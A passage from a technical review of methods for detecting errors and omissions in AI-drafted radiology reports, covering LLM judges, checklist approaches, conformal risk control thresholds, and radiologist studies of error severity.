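CARE checks one source sentence at a time. A simpler approach is to give a language model the source and the note and ask whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one in which they had removed, added or altered a fact. They measured how often a language model judge scored the faulty note lower, where guessing would give 0.5.

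| | Added or altered content | Removed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Eight judge designs | 0.79–0.94 | 0.50–0.63 |

They explain that the model can check an added statement against the source, while a removed one leaves no text to examine. Different wording and repeated votes did not solve the problem. The models Bologna and colleagues tested were similarly weak at detecting omissions planted in radiology reports.

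Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. The best ordinary judge with a similar false-alarm rate caught 8.3%. The improved method failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. It could likewise miss a nodule that a radiology draft mentions in the impression but never describes in the findings section.

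Some judges also mistake omissions for unsupported content. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK regulator's test in which a language model judging radiology impressions made this mistake, while radiologists distinguished the two.

### Turning the image into a list

Applying this approach to an AI-drafted report first requires a model to list the findings in the image. The comparison with the draft can't detect an omitted finding if the model missed it too, and findings the model invents can become false alarms. If the model lists 80% of the visible findings, and the comparison then catches 90% of the listed findings that are missing from the draft, overall recall is 72%.

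*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar two-step process for checking sentences. One model filled in a 12-item checklist from a chest X-ray without seeing the sentence. A checker then accepted or rejected the sentence using only the checklist. The process was scored by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a checker that ignores the image and 1 for a perfect one. Training the checklist model raised this score from 0.03 to 0.16 with a rule-based checker and from 0.02 to 0.14 with a medical language model.

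The test was hard because it used pairs of X-rays whose labels differed in only one finding, and those labels came from reports. Even so, these scores suggest that getting a reliable list of findings from the image is a much bigger obstacle than comparing that list with the draft.

### When a missing negative matters

A draft can also leave out a statement that a disease is absent. Suppose a doctor orders a CT to look for a pulmonary embolism, and the draft describes the lungs, heart and ribs but not the pulmonary arteries. Even if there is no clot, the draft leaves the doctor's question unanswered. The doctor might assume that the scan ruled out an embolism when nobody had checked, or might start unnecessary treatment. A report on an X-ray taken to check a feeding tube doesn't need to say "no pulmonary embolism". Whether a missing negative matters depends on why the scan was ordered, and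 RadMatch grades missing negatives on this principle.

An image classifier can't catch this kind of omission by listing abnormalities, because there may be no abnormality to list. A checklist based on the indication could:

1. A language model turns the indication into questions. "Fall from a ladder, right chest pain" might produce "Is there a rib fracture?" and "Is there a pneumothorax?"
2. It looks for an answer to each question in the draft and records it as yes, no, uncertain or missing.
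3. The software flags each missing answer and asks the radiologist to look at the image.

The software should not fill in the missing answers itself. Vosoughi and colleagues tested how eight language models check a sentence such as "no pleural effusion" against a checklist that doesn't mention effusions. When such sentences were true, the models' acceptance rates ranged from 1% to 97%, so they had no common rule for what a missing entry means. Recording every unmentioned finding as absent raised acceptance to at least 97% for all but one model, but those models also accepted 90% to 98% of the sentences that wrongly said a finding was absent. If software added "no pulmonary embolism" just because the draft didn't mention one, it could turn an omission into a hallucinated finding.

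No published study seems to have tested such a checklist on AI-drafted imaging reports. A checklist drawn from the clinical question would also miss abnormalities that the question doesn't cover. In the Israeli study of heart CTs, the original reports missed 10 of the 22 confirmed lung clots. Brin and colleagues suggest that a narrow clinical question can make radiologists less likely to notice other abnormalities. The checklist would therefore need to be used alongside a comparison with the image.

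## Setting the threshold for a flag

Most of the methods described so far produce a numerical score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which a sentence is flagged for a radiologist to check against the image again. Flagging more sentences catches more errors but also makes radiologists recheck more correct sentences.

RadFlag counts how many of ten extra drafts support a sentence. Zhang and colleagues tried it with two limits on false alarms. With a 2% limit, RadFlag flagged 103 MedVersa sentences, of which 84 were wrong. With a 5% limit, it flagged 201, of which 147 were wrong. The looser limit therefore caught 63 more errors but added 35 false alarms.

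The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless check. If a missed error is *k* times as bad, and a sentence has a probability *p* of being wrong, the average harm is *kp* without a flag and 1 − *p* with one, so a flag is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/(*k* + 1). For *k* = 9, that means flagging every sentence with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A missed pneumothorax is much worse than a missed old rib fracture, so using a single threshold for all sentences is a compromise.

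This calculation needs true probabilities, which few detectors provide. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) tested treating a raw score as a probability. They asked language models general-knowledge questions and accepted an answer if the model gave it, for example, at least a 90% chance of being true. More than 10% of the accepted answers were wrong because the models were overconfident. For some scores, no threshold works well. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) used report metrics to separate clinically significant errors from harmless differences. Even at the best-balanced threshold, most metrics that don't use a large language model were less than 55% accurate on both the significant errors and the harmless differences.

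### Conformal risk control

A safer approach is to choose the threshold using drafts whose errors are already known. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for doing this that keeps the average loss on new cases below a chosen limit, α. It has three requirements:

- A calibration set of *n* labelled items that nobody used to train the detector.
- A loss between 0 and 1 for each item, which never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. For false alarms, "more cautious" means flagging less.
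- Exchangeability, which means that the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases.

If a larger λ is more cautious and *R*(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set, the rule is to take the smallest λ for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

To see why the limit holds, suppose we also knew the new case's loss. We could then choose the least cautious threshold that keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases at or below α. Because the new case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, its expected loss at that threshold is also at most α. We don't know its loss, so the rule assumes the worst possible value, 1, which adds the term 1/(*n* + 1). This assumption can only make the threshold more cautious, and more caution never raises the loss, so the limit still holds.

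With 300 independent items and a limit of 5%, the rule becomes (300 × *R* + 1)/301 ≤ 0.05, so the average calibration loss *R* may not exceed 4.68%. If each item is either a false alarm or not, this allows up to 14 false alarms. The table shows an invented example in which a sentence is flagged when the number of drafts supporting it is below the threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms among 300 items | Plain average | Corrected value | Within 5%? |
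|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 4.00% | 4.32% | Yes |
| 6 | 14 | 4.67% | 4.98% | Yes |
| 7 | 15 | 5.00% | 5.32% | No |

The rule gives a threshold of 6, the least cautious one within the limit. The correction matters more for small calibration sets. For a 5% limit, the average loss on 100 items may not exceed 4.05%, and with fewer than 19 items no threshold can meet the limit.

The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, so one hospital's threshold may do worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many splits.

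The rule also limits only the chosen loss, so a detector can always meet a limit on false alarms by flagging nothing, or a limit on missed errors by flagging everything.

### What RadFlag's limit controls

Zhang and colleagues used this method to set RadFlag's thresholds, but their printed formula differs from the original in two ways. First, the correction factor is (*n* + 1)/*n* instead of *n*/(*n* + 1). *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) states the rule in a form that agrees with the original. The inverted factor is harmless, because with 300 items it lowers the permitted average from 4.68% to 4.65%.

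The second difference would matter if anyone followed the formula literally. RadFlag flags a sentence when its support is below λ, so raising λ produces more flags and more false alarms. The formula should take the largest λ that meets the limit, but as printed it takes the smallest, which is always 0 and flags nothing. The published thresholds are 6 and 4, so this is probably a misprint rather than an error in the experiment.

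The loss is 1 if a sentence is correct and flagged, and 0 otherwise. The formula averages the loss over all sentences, including the wrong ones, so the limit applies to the first row of this table, which gives the test results for the 5% limit.

| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all sentences that are correct and flagged | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Share of correct sentences that are flagged | 6.0% | 8.6% |

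Zhang and colleagues informally describe the limit as applying to the share of factual statements that RadFlag flags. This share, shown in the second row, exceeds 5% for both generators. Calibrating on correct sentences alone would control it. The limit doesn't directly control flag precision or the share of errors missed, which was above 70% for both generators.

The limit is also an average over all categories of findings. RadFlag flagged 21% of MedVersa's correct sentences about devices but 2% of those about the pleura, calculated from the published counts. Zhang and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for different categories, which would need enough calibration data for each one.

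### Sentences from the same report

The calibration set had 300 reports and roughly 2,000 sentences, but sentences from the same report aren't independent. If a blurred image makes the extra drafts disagree about everything, RadFlag may flag every correct sentence in that report. Treating the sentences as independent would raise the permitted average loss to 4.95%. More importantly, the threshold is less certain than it looks, because 2,000 sentences from 300 images contain less information than 2,000 from separate images.

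One solution is to calibrate on whole reports instead of sentences. The loss for a report could be the share of its sentences that are correct but flagged, which lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as λ rises. With 300 reports, the permitted average loss would be 4.68%. This controls a slightly different quantity, because a three-sentence report counts as much as a twelve-sentence one.

Reports on the same patient aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues took 508 reports from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR, which covers only about 290 patients, and split them at random by report into calibration and test sets. Some patients probably ended up in both sets, which would make the two sets more alike than a calibration set and future patients would be. They also favoured reports with few references to earlier scans, so a threshold for ordinary hospital reports would need a new calibration set.

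### Limits on other kinds of error

Radiologists may care more about missed errors or flag precision than about the quantity that RadFlag limits. The rule can easily be used to limit missed errors. For medical summaries, Bedi and colleagues set the loss to 1 if any hallucinated sentence goes unflagged. They calibrate their two thresholds for omissions together.

Flag precision is harder to control, because it can rise or fall as the threshold changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such a loss, the rule can produce an expected loss close to the maximum. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at any more cautious threshold, which restores the guarantee but can make the detector far too cautious. A second approach adjusts the average loss curve instead of each item's loss, but its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows very large, according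 to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026).

A system can also delete doubtful statements to limit the errors in what remains. *IntroConformal* (2026) limits the share of false claims among those kept in each response, using a statistical upper bound at each candidate threshold. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied a related filter to medical reports by three generators, including MAIRA-2. The filtered reports met their factuality targets with every type of score tested, while the unfiltered ones fell far short. Like automatic correction, this kind of filter can also delete true findings.

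### Selecting whole reports

Conformal alignment, the method developed by Gui and colleagues, selects drafts that are probably good enough to use and leaves the rest for expert review. It limits the average share of bad drafts among those selected, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The method has four steps:

1. Compare drafts with reference reports and label each draft good or bad.
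2. Train a simple model on some of these drafts to predict which are good, using features such as the similarity between ten drafts of the same image.
3. Score the remaining labelled drafts, which form the calibration set, and a batch of new drafts.
4. Lower the cut-off for selection as far as possible while the estimated share of bad drafts stays within the limit.

If there are *n* calibration drafts and *m* new ones, and *b* bad calibration drafts and *s* new drafts score at or above the cut-off, the estimate is

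*m*/(*n* + 1) × (1 + *b*)/*s*

(Gui and colleagues give each draft a p-value and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for many simultaneous tests, which selects the same drafts.)

For example, with 199 calibration drafts, 100 new drafts and a limit of 10%, suppose 7 bad calibration drafts and 40 new drafts qualify at a cut-off of 0.7. The estimate is 100/200 × 8/40 = 10%, so the method can select all 40 new drafts. If lowering the cut-off to 0.6 raises the counts to 15 and 50, the estimate is 16%, which is above the limit.

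The guarantee is less useful when drafts arrive one at a time, as they often do in an emergency department. With a single new draft, the rule limits only the chance that the draft is both bad and selected. RadFlag limits the same kind of quantity, which can be small just because a method rarely selects anything. To limit the share of bad drafts among those selected, the hospital has to process drafts in batches.

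Gui and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-CXR with a small generator built from an image encoder and the 2019 language model GPT-2. Over 500 runs, the share of bad drafts among those selected stayed within the limit on average. About 500 labelled reports were enough, including 150 for calibration. The method selected a smaller share of the good drafts than of the correct answers in the question-answering tests, where results depended heavily on the model. With a 5% limit, it selected about half of the correct answers from Llama 2 but almost none from the weaker OPT.

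The definition of a good draft was very lenient. CheXbert marked each of its 14 labels as positive or not in the draft and the reference report, and the draft passed if at least 12 matched. Suppose the only abnormality in the reference is a pneumothorax, and the draft describes a normal chest. The reports differ on "Pneumothorax" and "No Finding", but the other 12 labels match, so the draft passes. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert can disagree with human judgement and suggest using human labels. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) found no positive association between CheXbert scores and radiologists' judgement of drafts.

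### Errors of different sizes

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the approach to losses that can take any value from 0 to 1, so a draft need not be simply good or bad. Its method, SCoRE, offers two guarantees. One limits the total loss from all selected drafts, and the other limits the average loss per selected draft. With a limit of 0.05 and 200 new drafts, the total loss may be at most 10 on average. Selecting 20 drafts with a loss of 0.5 each would meet that limit, but their average loss would be ten times what the second guarantee allows.

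SCoRE calculates an e-value, *E*, for each new draft. *E* is never negative and is constructed so that *L* × *E* averages at most 1, where *L* is the draft's unknown loss. For the first guarantee, the method selects a draft if *E* is at least 1/α. For a selected draft, α*E* is at least 1, so its loss is no greater than α*LE*, which averages at most α. For the second guarantee, the method compares the e-values across the whole batch.

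Bai and Jin tested SCoRE with the same generator, using 200 reports to train the predictor, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing. Both kinds of loss stayed within their limits on average over 100 runs. This suggests a small calibration set can be enough, although the generator is far weaker than current ones.

The loss again came from CheXbert labels. A mismatch counted as 1 if the reference label was positive and as 1/2 otherwise, and the researchers rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. Missing a pneumothorax therefore adds twice as much to the loss as inventing one, but no more than missing an old fracture. The labels also distinguish "absent" from "not mentioned", so by the published definition, adding three harmless statements that the radiologist left out, such as "no fracture", would increase the loss more than missing a pneumothorax.

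### When a threshold stops working

All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. A new generator can break that assumption even if it is better. If an update to MedVersa raised the share of correct sentences from 63% to 95% and RadFlag still flagged 6.0% of the correct sentences, false alarms would rise from 3.8% to 5.7% of all sentences, above the limit. Changing the prompt or temperature can also alter how often drafts agree, and so can a new scanner if its images differ in ways that affect the generator.

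A change in the mix of patients can do more damage. Suppose a fixed cut-off selects 60% of good drafts and 8% of bad ones. The table compares a general ward, where 60% of drafts are good, with an intensive care unit, where 30% are.

| Per 100 drafts | General ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts selected | 36 | 18 |
| Bad drafts selected | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Share of selected drafts that are bad | 8% | 24% |

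Running conformal alignment on a batch from intensive care would help only partly. Its estimate would account for the smaller number of qualifying drafts, but would still base the number of bad drafts on data from the general ward. At the same cut-off, the estimate would be about 14%, compared with the true 24%.

Bai and Jin correct for such differences by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If intensive care patients make up 20% of the calibration set but 60% of the new cases, each of them gets a weight of 3 and every other patient 0.5. The guarantee holds exactly if the weights are known. If they are estimated, it holds approximately, and the approximation improves as the data grow.

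Weighting also assumes that similar cases carry the same risk of error in the calibration data and the new data. That may hold when the patient mix changes, but not for a new generator, or for a hospital whose radiologists write shorter reports and so leave more true findings out of the reference. Weighting can't help with a type of scanner that is missing from the calibration set. Bai and Jin tested weighting on drug data and simulations, and neither chest X-ray study applied its threshold at another hospital.

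It is safest to recalibrate on a few hundred local cases after any major change. These should be a random sample of all drafts, because flagged drafts contain more errors than usual. Radiologists should write the reference reports without seeing the drafts, so that they don't copy the generator's mistakes. Small changes in the false-alarm rate are hard to detect. If the true rate is 5%, a check of 300 independent sentences has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss a rise to 7%.

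## Whether flags catch the errors clinicians consider serious

A threshold that keeps false alarms within their limit can still miss errors that harm patients. Flag recall, flag precision and AUROC count every wrong sentence equally, whether it misstates the position of a breathing tube or which rib has an old fracture. A detector that catches mostly harmless errors can therefore score the same as one that catches mostly dangerous ones.

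### Recall on serious errors

A more useful measure is recall on clinically significant errors at a fixed amount of review. Suppose a radiologist has time to recheck a share *b* of the sentences in a set of drafts. The software flags the sentences with the highest uncertainty scores until it reaches that share, and then

recall on serious errors = flagged serious errors / all serious errors

The measure requires a fixed *b* because a detector that flags everything has 100% recall. Fixing *b* also provides a baseline, since random flags would catch a share *b* of the serious errors on average.

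In an invented set of 1,000 draft sentences, 300 are wrong, 90 of them seriously. The detector has a flag recall of 28% and a flag precision of 73%, the figures Zhang and colleagues reported for RadFlag on MedVersa's drafts. It catches 84 errors with about 115 flags, so the radiologist rechecks 11.5% of the sentences. The table shows three results that fit these figures.

| Recall on serious errors | Serious errors caught | Serious errors missed | Minor errors caught | Flags per serious error caught |
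|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (half the overall rate) | 13 | 77 | 71 of 210 | 9 |
| 28% (the overall rate) | 25 | 65 | 59 of 210 | 5 |
| 56% (twice the overall rate) | 50 | 40 | 34 of 210 | 2 |

Flagging 115 sentences at random would catch about 10 serious errors. With its recall on serious errors at half its overall recall, the detector catches only two or three more, even though its overall recall is more than double that of random flagging.

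There is no strong reason to expect flags to catch serious and minor errors at the same rate. RadFlag's recall on MedVersa's drafts ranged from 13% for the pleura, the category that includes pneumothorax, to 64% for bones.

The table also doesn't count omissions, which a sentence score can't flag. If the same drafts had 90 serious omissions, catching 25 serious errors would mean a recall of 14% on all 180 serious errors.

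### Radiologists' verdicts on 970 drafts

Testing whether flags catch serious errors requires someone to judge which errors are serious. In a study published in November 2026 by Kontogeorgis and colleagues, radiologists made that judgment while looking at the images. The researchers took one examination from each of 293 patients in the MIMIC-CXR test set and had MedGemma 27B write ten draft reports per examination. Two board-certified radiologists reviewed all ten drafts for 97 of the examinations, 970 drafts in total.

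The radiologists followed a set of criteria called CLARITY, which has 12 categories, including pneumothorax, heart outline, bones and foreign material. For each category in each draft, a radiologist recorded whether it was relevant to the patient's care and whether the draft's account of it was correct, incorrect or missing. A draft is admissible if it gets every relevant category right, even if it has errors in irrelevant ones.

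By this standard, 39.4% of the drafts were admissible. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports (31%), about ten times the share of original reports with a critical error in the Mayo Clinic study. The two standards differ, and checking 12 categories one by one probably reveals problems that a reader of free text would miss. But most of the detectors described here used labels from original MIMIC-CXR reports. If about three in ten of those reports are wrong about something important, many of the labels for serious errors are wrong too.

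Kontogeorgis and colleagues then checked whether automatic metrics agreed with the radiologists. For each examination, they compared the average score of the ten drafts with the share of them the radiologists had accepted.

| Metric | Rank correlation with the radiologists | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| RadCliQ | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
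| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.13 | −0.34 to 0.09 |

GREEN did best, plausibly because its score leaves out insignificant errors. Because of the averaging, though, the 0.70 shows only that GREEN can distinguish examinations with mostly good drafts from those with mostly bad ones, not that it can identify the good draft among ten.

CheXbert F1, which doesn't weight errors by seriousness, did worse than even BLEU. This is a problem for the guarantees of Gui and colleagues and of Bai and Jin, which also rest on CheXbert labels, although they compared the labels differently. Their methods can limit the rate of label mismatches without limiting the rate of drafts that a radiologist would reject.

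### Sets of drafts with a guarantee

Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested two conformal methods, Conformal Language Modeling (CLM) and SCOPE-Gen, on this problem. Both give the radiologist a set of drafts instead of one. They add drafts until the set should contain at least one admissible draft in a chosen share of cases. The researchers set targets of 70% and 55% for this share, called the coverage.

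They first calibrated the methods on the other 196 examinations without radiologists, treating a draft as admissible if its CheXbert F1 was at least 0.4. Requiring every label to match left too few admissible drafts to calibrate on. They then measured coverage on the 97 examinations using the radiologists' verdicts. The ranges cover two versions of each method.

| Target coverage | Method | Actual coverage | Drafts per set |
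|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | CLM | 75–76% | 9.6–9.9 |
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen | 67–68% | 4.7–5.0 |
| 55% | CLM | 67–77% | 8.1–10.0 |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen | 53–54% | 2.0–2.2 |

CLM met its targets by including nearly every draft. SCOPE-Gen fell slightly short, but with 97 examinations the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

Coverage came close to the targets even though CheXbert F1 had no positive correlation with the radiologists' verdicts, probably because a cut-off of 0.4 happens to pass drafts about as often as the radiologists did, but not the same drafts. The match does not hold at a different cut-off. At 0.5, CLM could no longer produce a set for the 70% target, and at 0.6 neither method could.

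The researchers also calibrated both methods using the radiologists' verdicts. They randomly split the 97 examinations into 77 for calibration and 20 for testing, and repeated this 100 times.

| Target coverage | Method | Successful calibrations out of 100 | Average coverage | Drafts per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | CLM | 3–6 | 64–65% | 8.0–8.9 |
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen | 31–100 | 62–73% | 5.5–8.6 |
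| 55% | CLM | 48–55 | 70–72% | 7.8 |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen | 100 | 56–60% | 3.1 |

A calibration fails when the method can't find a set of limited size that meets the target. The averages include only successful calibrations, so CLM's figures for the 70% target come from just a few runs and are very weak evidence.

So many calibrations failed at 70% because extra drafts help less than one would expect. Some sets had a fixed number of drafts, so their coverage can be compared with that of independent drafts, each with a 39.4% chance of being admissible.

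| Drafts in the set | Sets with an admissible draft | Expected if drafts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 53% | 63% |
| 3 | 60% | 78% |
| 5 | 67% | 92% |
| 10 | 77% | 99% |

For nearly a quarter of the examinations, the radiologists rejected all ten drafts, and they considered the errors relevant to the patient's care. This fits the weakness of sampling methods described earlier, that a model often repeats its errors, although the ten drafts may have contained different mistakes.

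A set of drafts is also of limited practical use, because a radiologist who receives five has to read them all, and in a third of cases none is acceptable.

The study has several limits. The 97 examinations are the ones the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample. All the images come from one public dataset and all the drafts from one generator. Kontogeorgis and colleagues report no figure for how well the two radiologists agreed. The verdicts apply to categories and whole drafts, so the published results don't show which sentences a detector should have flagged.

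### Inserted errors that radiologists considered harmless

Serious errors seem easier to get by inserting them into reports, because the researchers choose what to insert. Corbière and colleagues did this for MetricEval-BodyCT, a test set they released with RadMatch in September 2026. They took 100 CT reports, 50 on the chest and 50 on the abdomen and pelvis, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write three altered copies of each. Each copy contained zero to seven errors, all meant to be clinically significant.

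Two of four radiologists then compared each copy with the original report, without knowing what Claude had changed. They recorded each error they found and whether it was significant, meaning that it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. Across 600 readings, they logged 1,582 errors and rated 29% significant.

| | Errors logged | Rated significant |
|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 741 | 262 (35%) |
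| Abdominal and pelvic CT | 841 | 198 (24%) |
| Total | 1,582 | 460 (29%) |

In 32 readings of copies without inserted errors, the radiologists logged three errors, none of them significant, so they were not just finding fault with the wording. Claude had inserted 1,072 errors, and two radiologists read each copy, which gave 2,144 chances to mark an inserted error as significant. The radiologists did so at most 460 times, or about one time in five. In the other cases, they either missed the error or didn't consider it significant.

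Hallucinated findings made up 57% of the logged errors, and the radiologists rated 71% of them insignificant. An invented simple kidney cyst, for example, would rarely change treatment. The share rated insignificant fell from 83% in copies with one or two inserted errors to 65% in copies with five to seven. Claude may have run out of harmless findings to add, or the radiologists may have become stricter when a report contained many mistakes.

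These figures make it hard to interpret any test that inserts "serious" errors and measures how many a detector finds. Unless clinicians have confirmed the severity of each error, a detector with 80% recall might be finding mostly errors they would ignore. The figures also do not show how severe a report generator's own mistakes are.

### How far radiologists agree on severity

Researchers define severity in two ways, and the choice affects which errors count as serious. Some grade errors by the subject of the finding, however small the error, as in the ReXTrust study. Others grade them by their consequences, as the radiologists did for MetricEval-BodyCT and Wang and Li did with their three-point scale. CRIMSON combines both.

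Even with a shared definition, radiologists often disagree about which errors are significant. The MetricEval-BodyCT radiologists agreed fairly well when ranking the altered reports by total number of errors (Kendall's tau of 0.69), but much less when ranking them by number of significant errors (0.40).

The Mayo Clinic study also found that radiologists disagreed about how serious errors were. Three radiologists gave each report a score of 1 for a critical error, 2 for an insignificant error or 3 for an acceptable report. Sharma and colleagues measured their agreement as a Kendall's W of 0.44, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. In one case, an AI draft placed the tip of a new catheter in the right axillary vein and recommended moving it. One radiologist changed the vein to the subclavian and called the error critical. Another accepted the catheter sentence but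 added that the image cut off a corner of the right lung, which counted as an insignificant omission. The third changed nothing. Their disagreement about how much the name of the vein mattered is understandable, since the draft already recommended moving the catheter.

Agreement was higher among three cardiothoracic radiologists who counted errors in RadPref, a set of 200 chest X-ray reports from the developers of CRIMSON. Corbière and colleagues calculated an average tau between the radiologists of 0.77 for significant errors and 0.89 for all errors, so significance was again harder to agree on than the errors themselves. The three radiologists share a specialty and used a detailed severity scale, which may explain the higher agreement.

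In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists judged whether 100 liver MRI reports, 40 of them AI-written, were acceptable. One accepted 75% of the AI reports and 95% of the originals, and the other accepted 70% and 100%. They must therefore have disagreed on at least five reports, which limits kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, to about 0.77 for that decision. The paper reports 0.97, which would be almost perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.77 is still good, but judging a whole report is simpler than grading every error in it.

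When radiologists disagree about which errors are serious, a detector's measured recall on serious errors can depend on whose labels are used. A test should therefore have several radiologists label the errors, then either use the majority label or report recall separately for each radiologist.

### Language models as judges of severity

Because radiologists' time is scarce, researchers often use a language model to determine which errors are significant. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (June 2026) tested how well this works on 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In half of the pairs, the second report contained an error that clinicians considered significant. In the other half, it differed only in harmless ways, such as a synonym or a negligible change in a measurement. The table shows the share of each half that a method classified correctly.

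| Method | Significant errors | Harmless differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84% |
| CRIMSON | 75% | 80.5% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |

Most of the language models caught nearly every significant error but also treated many harmless differences as significant. These false alarms matter more outside the test, where harmless differences are common. If 29% of the differences between two reports were significant, as in MetricEval-BodyCT, only about 41% of the differences GPT-5.1 called significant would actually be significant, compared with about 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These estimates assume that all of a model's mistakes on harmless pairs come from overrating them.

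GREEN could do poorly here and still reach a correlation of 0.70 with the CLARITY verdicts because the two tests differ. Each pair in this test isolates one kind of difference, so GREEN has to score a single change correctly. In the CLARITY study, it could average over ten drafts, many of them with several errors.

The researchers also tried having models list the differences first and then grade each one. This made GPT-5.1 better at recognising harmless differences (69.5%) but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much worse (51%). Training helped a small model, MedGemma-4B, more. After training on 4,000 synthetic pairs, its accuracy rose from 49% to 75.5% on significant errors and from 9% to 80% on harmless differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote those pairs from descriptions of error types it had drawn up by analysing the test cases. The researchers barred it from reusing the cases, but the trained model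 may still have had an advantage on this test.

All of these models are now dated, but newer ones may not solve the problem. When Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight language models, seven of them, including GPT-6 Astra, agreed with the radiologists at between 0.40 and 0.48 on the significant errors in MetricEval-BodyCT. The radiologists agreed with one another at 0.40, so a better model has little room to show improvement. The lack of a stable human standard is now a bigger obstacle than limits in the models' medical knowledge.

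Baharoon and colleagues had a written severity guide for chest X-rays. On these images, GPT-5.2 agreed with each of the three RadPref radiologists on the severity of 75% to 82% of the errors that both had found. Most disagreements were by one severity level. These percentages exclude errors that only the model or only the radiologist found.

Imperfect severity grades could still improve flagging. Software could rank sentences by the chance of an error multiplied by a weight for the finding's severity. If a detector gives "small pneumothorax" a 20% chance of being wrong and "mild atelectasis" a 60% chance, CRIMSON's weights of 1 for an urgent finding and 0.25 for one that needs no action would give the pneumothorax a score of 0.20 and the atelectasis 0.15, so the radiologist would check the pneumothorax first. Normal statements would need weights too, because a false "no pneumothorax" can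 be among the most dangerous sentences in a draft. RadMatch's grades for normal statements could supply them.

### The test that is missing

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that reports what share of a report generator's own errors are flagged at each level of severity, although medical journals may contain one.

ReXTrust's AUROC of 0.896 on significant findings relies on severity grades that GPT-4o assigned by subject, and an AUROC doesn't give the recall at a particular amount of review. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared ConRad's scores with clinicians' ratings on only 50 reports, and the clinicians rated whether each sentence was acceptable, not how much harm an error could do. Wang and Li graded the severity of natural errors and also tested an alarm that flagged every output longer than 745 characters. It caught 68.7% of the outputs with an error and left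 89.3% of the rest unflagged. They didn't calculate these figures for severe errors alone, although they had the grades to do so.

*Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) sorts flags by severity. A proofreading agent built on DeepSeek-R1 flagged 90 of 638 reports, with 6 critical, 40 major and 44 minor flags. Calculating recall for critical errors would also require a count of those the agent missed.

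A proper test would have four steps:

1. A report generator writes drafts for images that neither it nor the detector has seen in training.
2. Several radiologists compare each draft with the image, mark errors and omissions, and grade the likely consequence of each one. They don't see the flags.
3. The detector scores every sentence.
4. The researchers report the share of serious errors among the riskiest 5%, 10% and 20% of sentences, next to what random flags would catch.

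The CLARITY data come close to what this requires. They include ten drafts per image, which a sampling method needs, and radiologists' verdicts on relevance and accuracy in 12 categories. Kontogeorgis and colleagues plan to release the drafts and annotations once their paper is published. Other researchers could then match each draft sentence to its category and measure how often a method such as RadFlag flags a sentence in a category that is both relevant and wrong. They could also count omissions, because the radiologists labeled missing findings separately.

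The number of drafts such a test needs depends heavily on the generator. With 90 serious errors, a measured recall of 28% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from the 11.5% that random flags would catch. The radiologists rejected 61% of MedGemma's drafts, so about 150 drafts might supply 90 serious errors. MAIRA-X made a critical error in 4.6% of its drafts, or 3.1% after the senior radiologists' review. At those rates, radiologists would have to read 2,000 to 2,900 drafts to find 90 with a critical error, and more if many of the errors were omissions. Testing on a weak generator therefore takes fewer drafts, but hospitals are more likely to use strong ones, and a detector that catches a weak generator's serious errors may not catch a strong one's.

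## How radiologists respond to drafts and flags

A flag helps the patient only if the radiologist looks at the image again and makes the right decision. The errors a detector misses also matter, because a radiologist who relies on flags may read unflagged sentences less carefully.

If the detector flags a share *r* of the serious errors, and the radiologist corrects a flagged error with probability *a* and an unflagged one with probability *b*, then

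share of serious errors corrected = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

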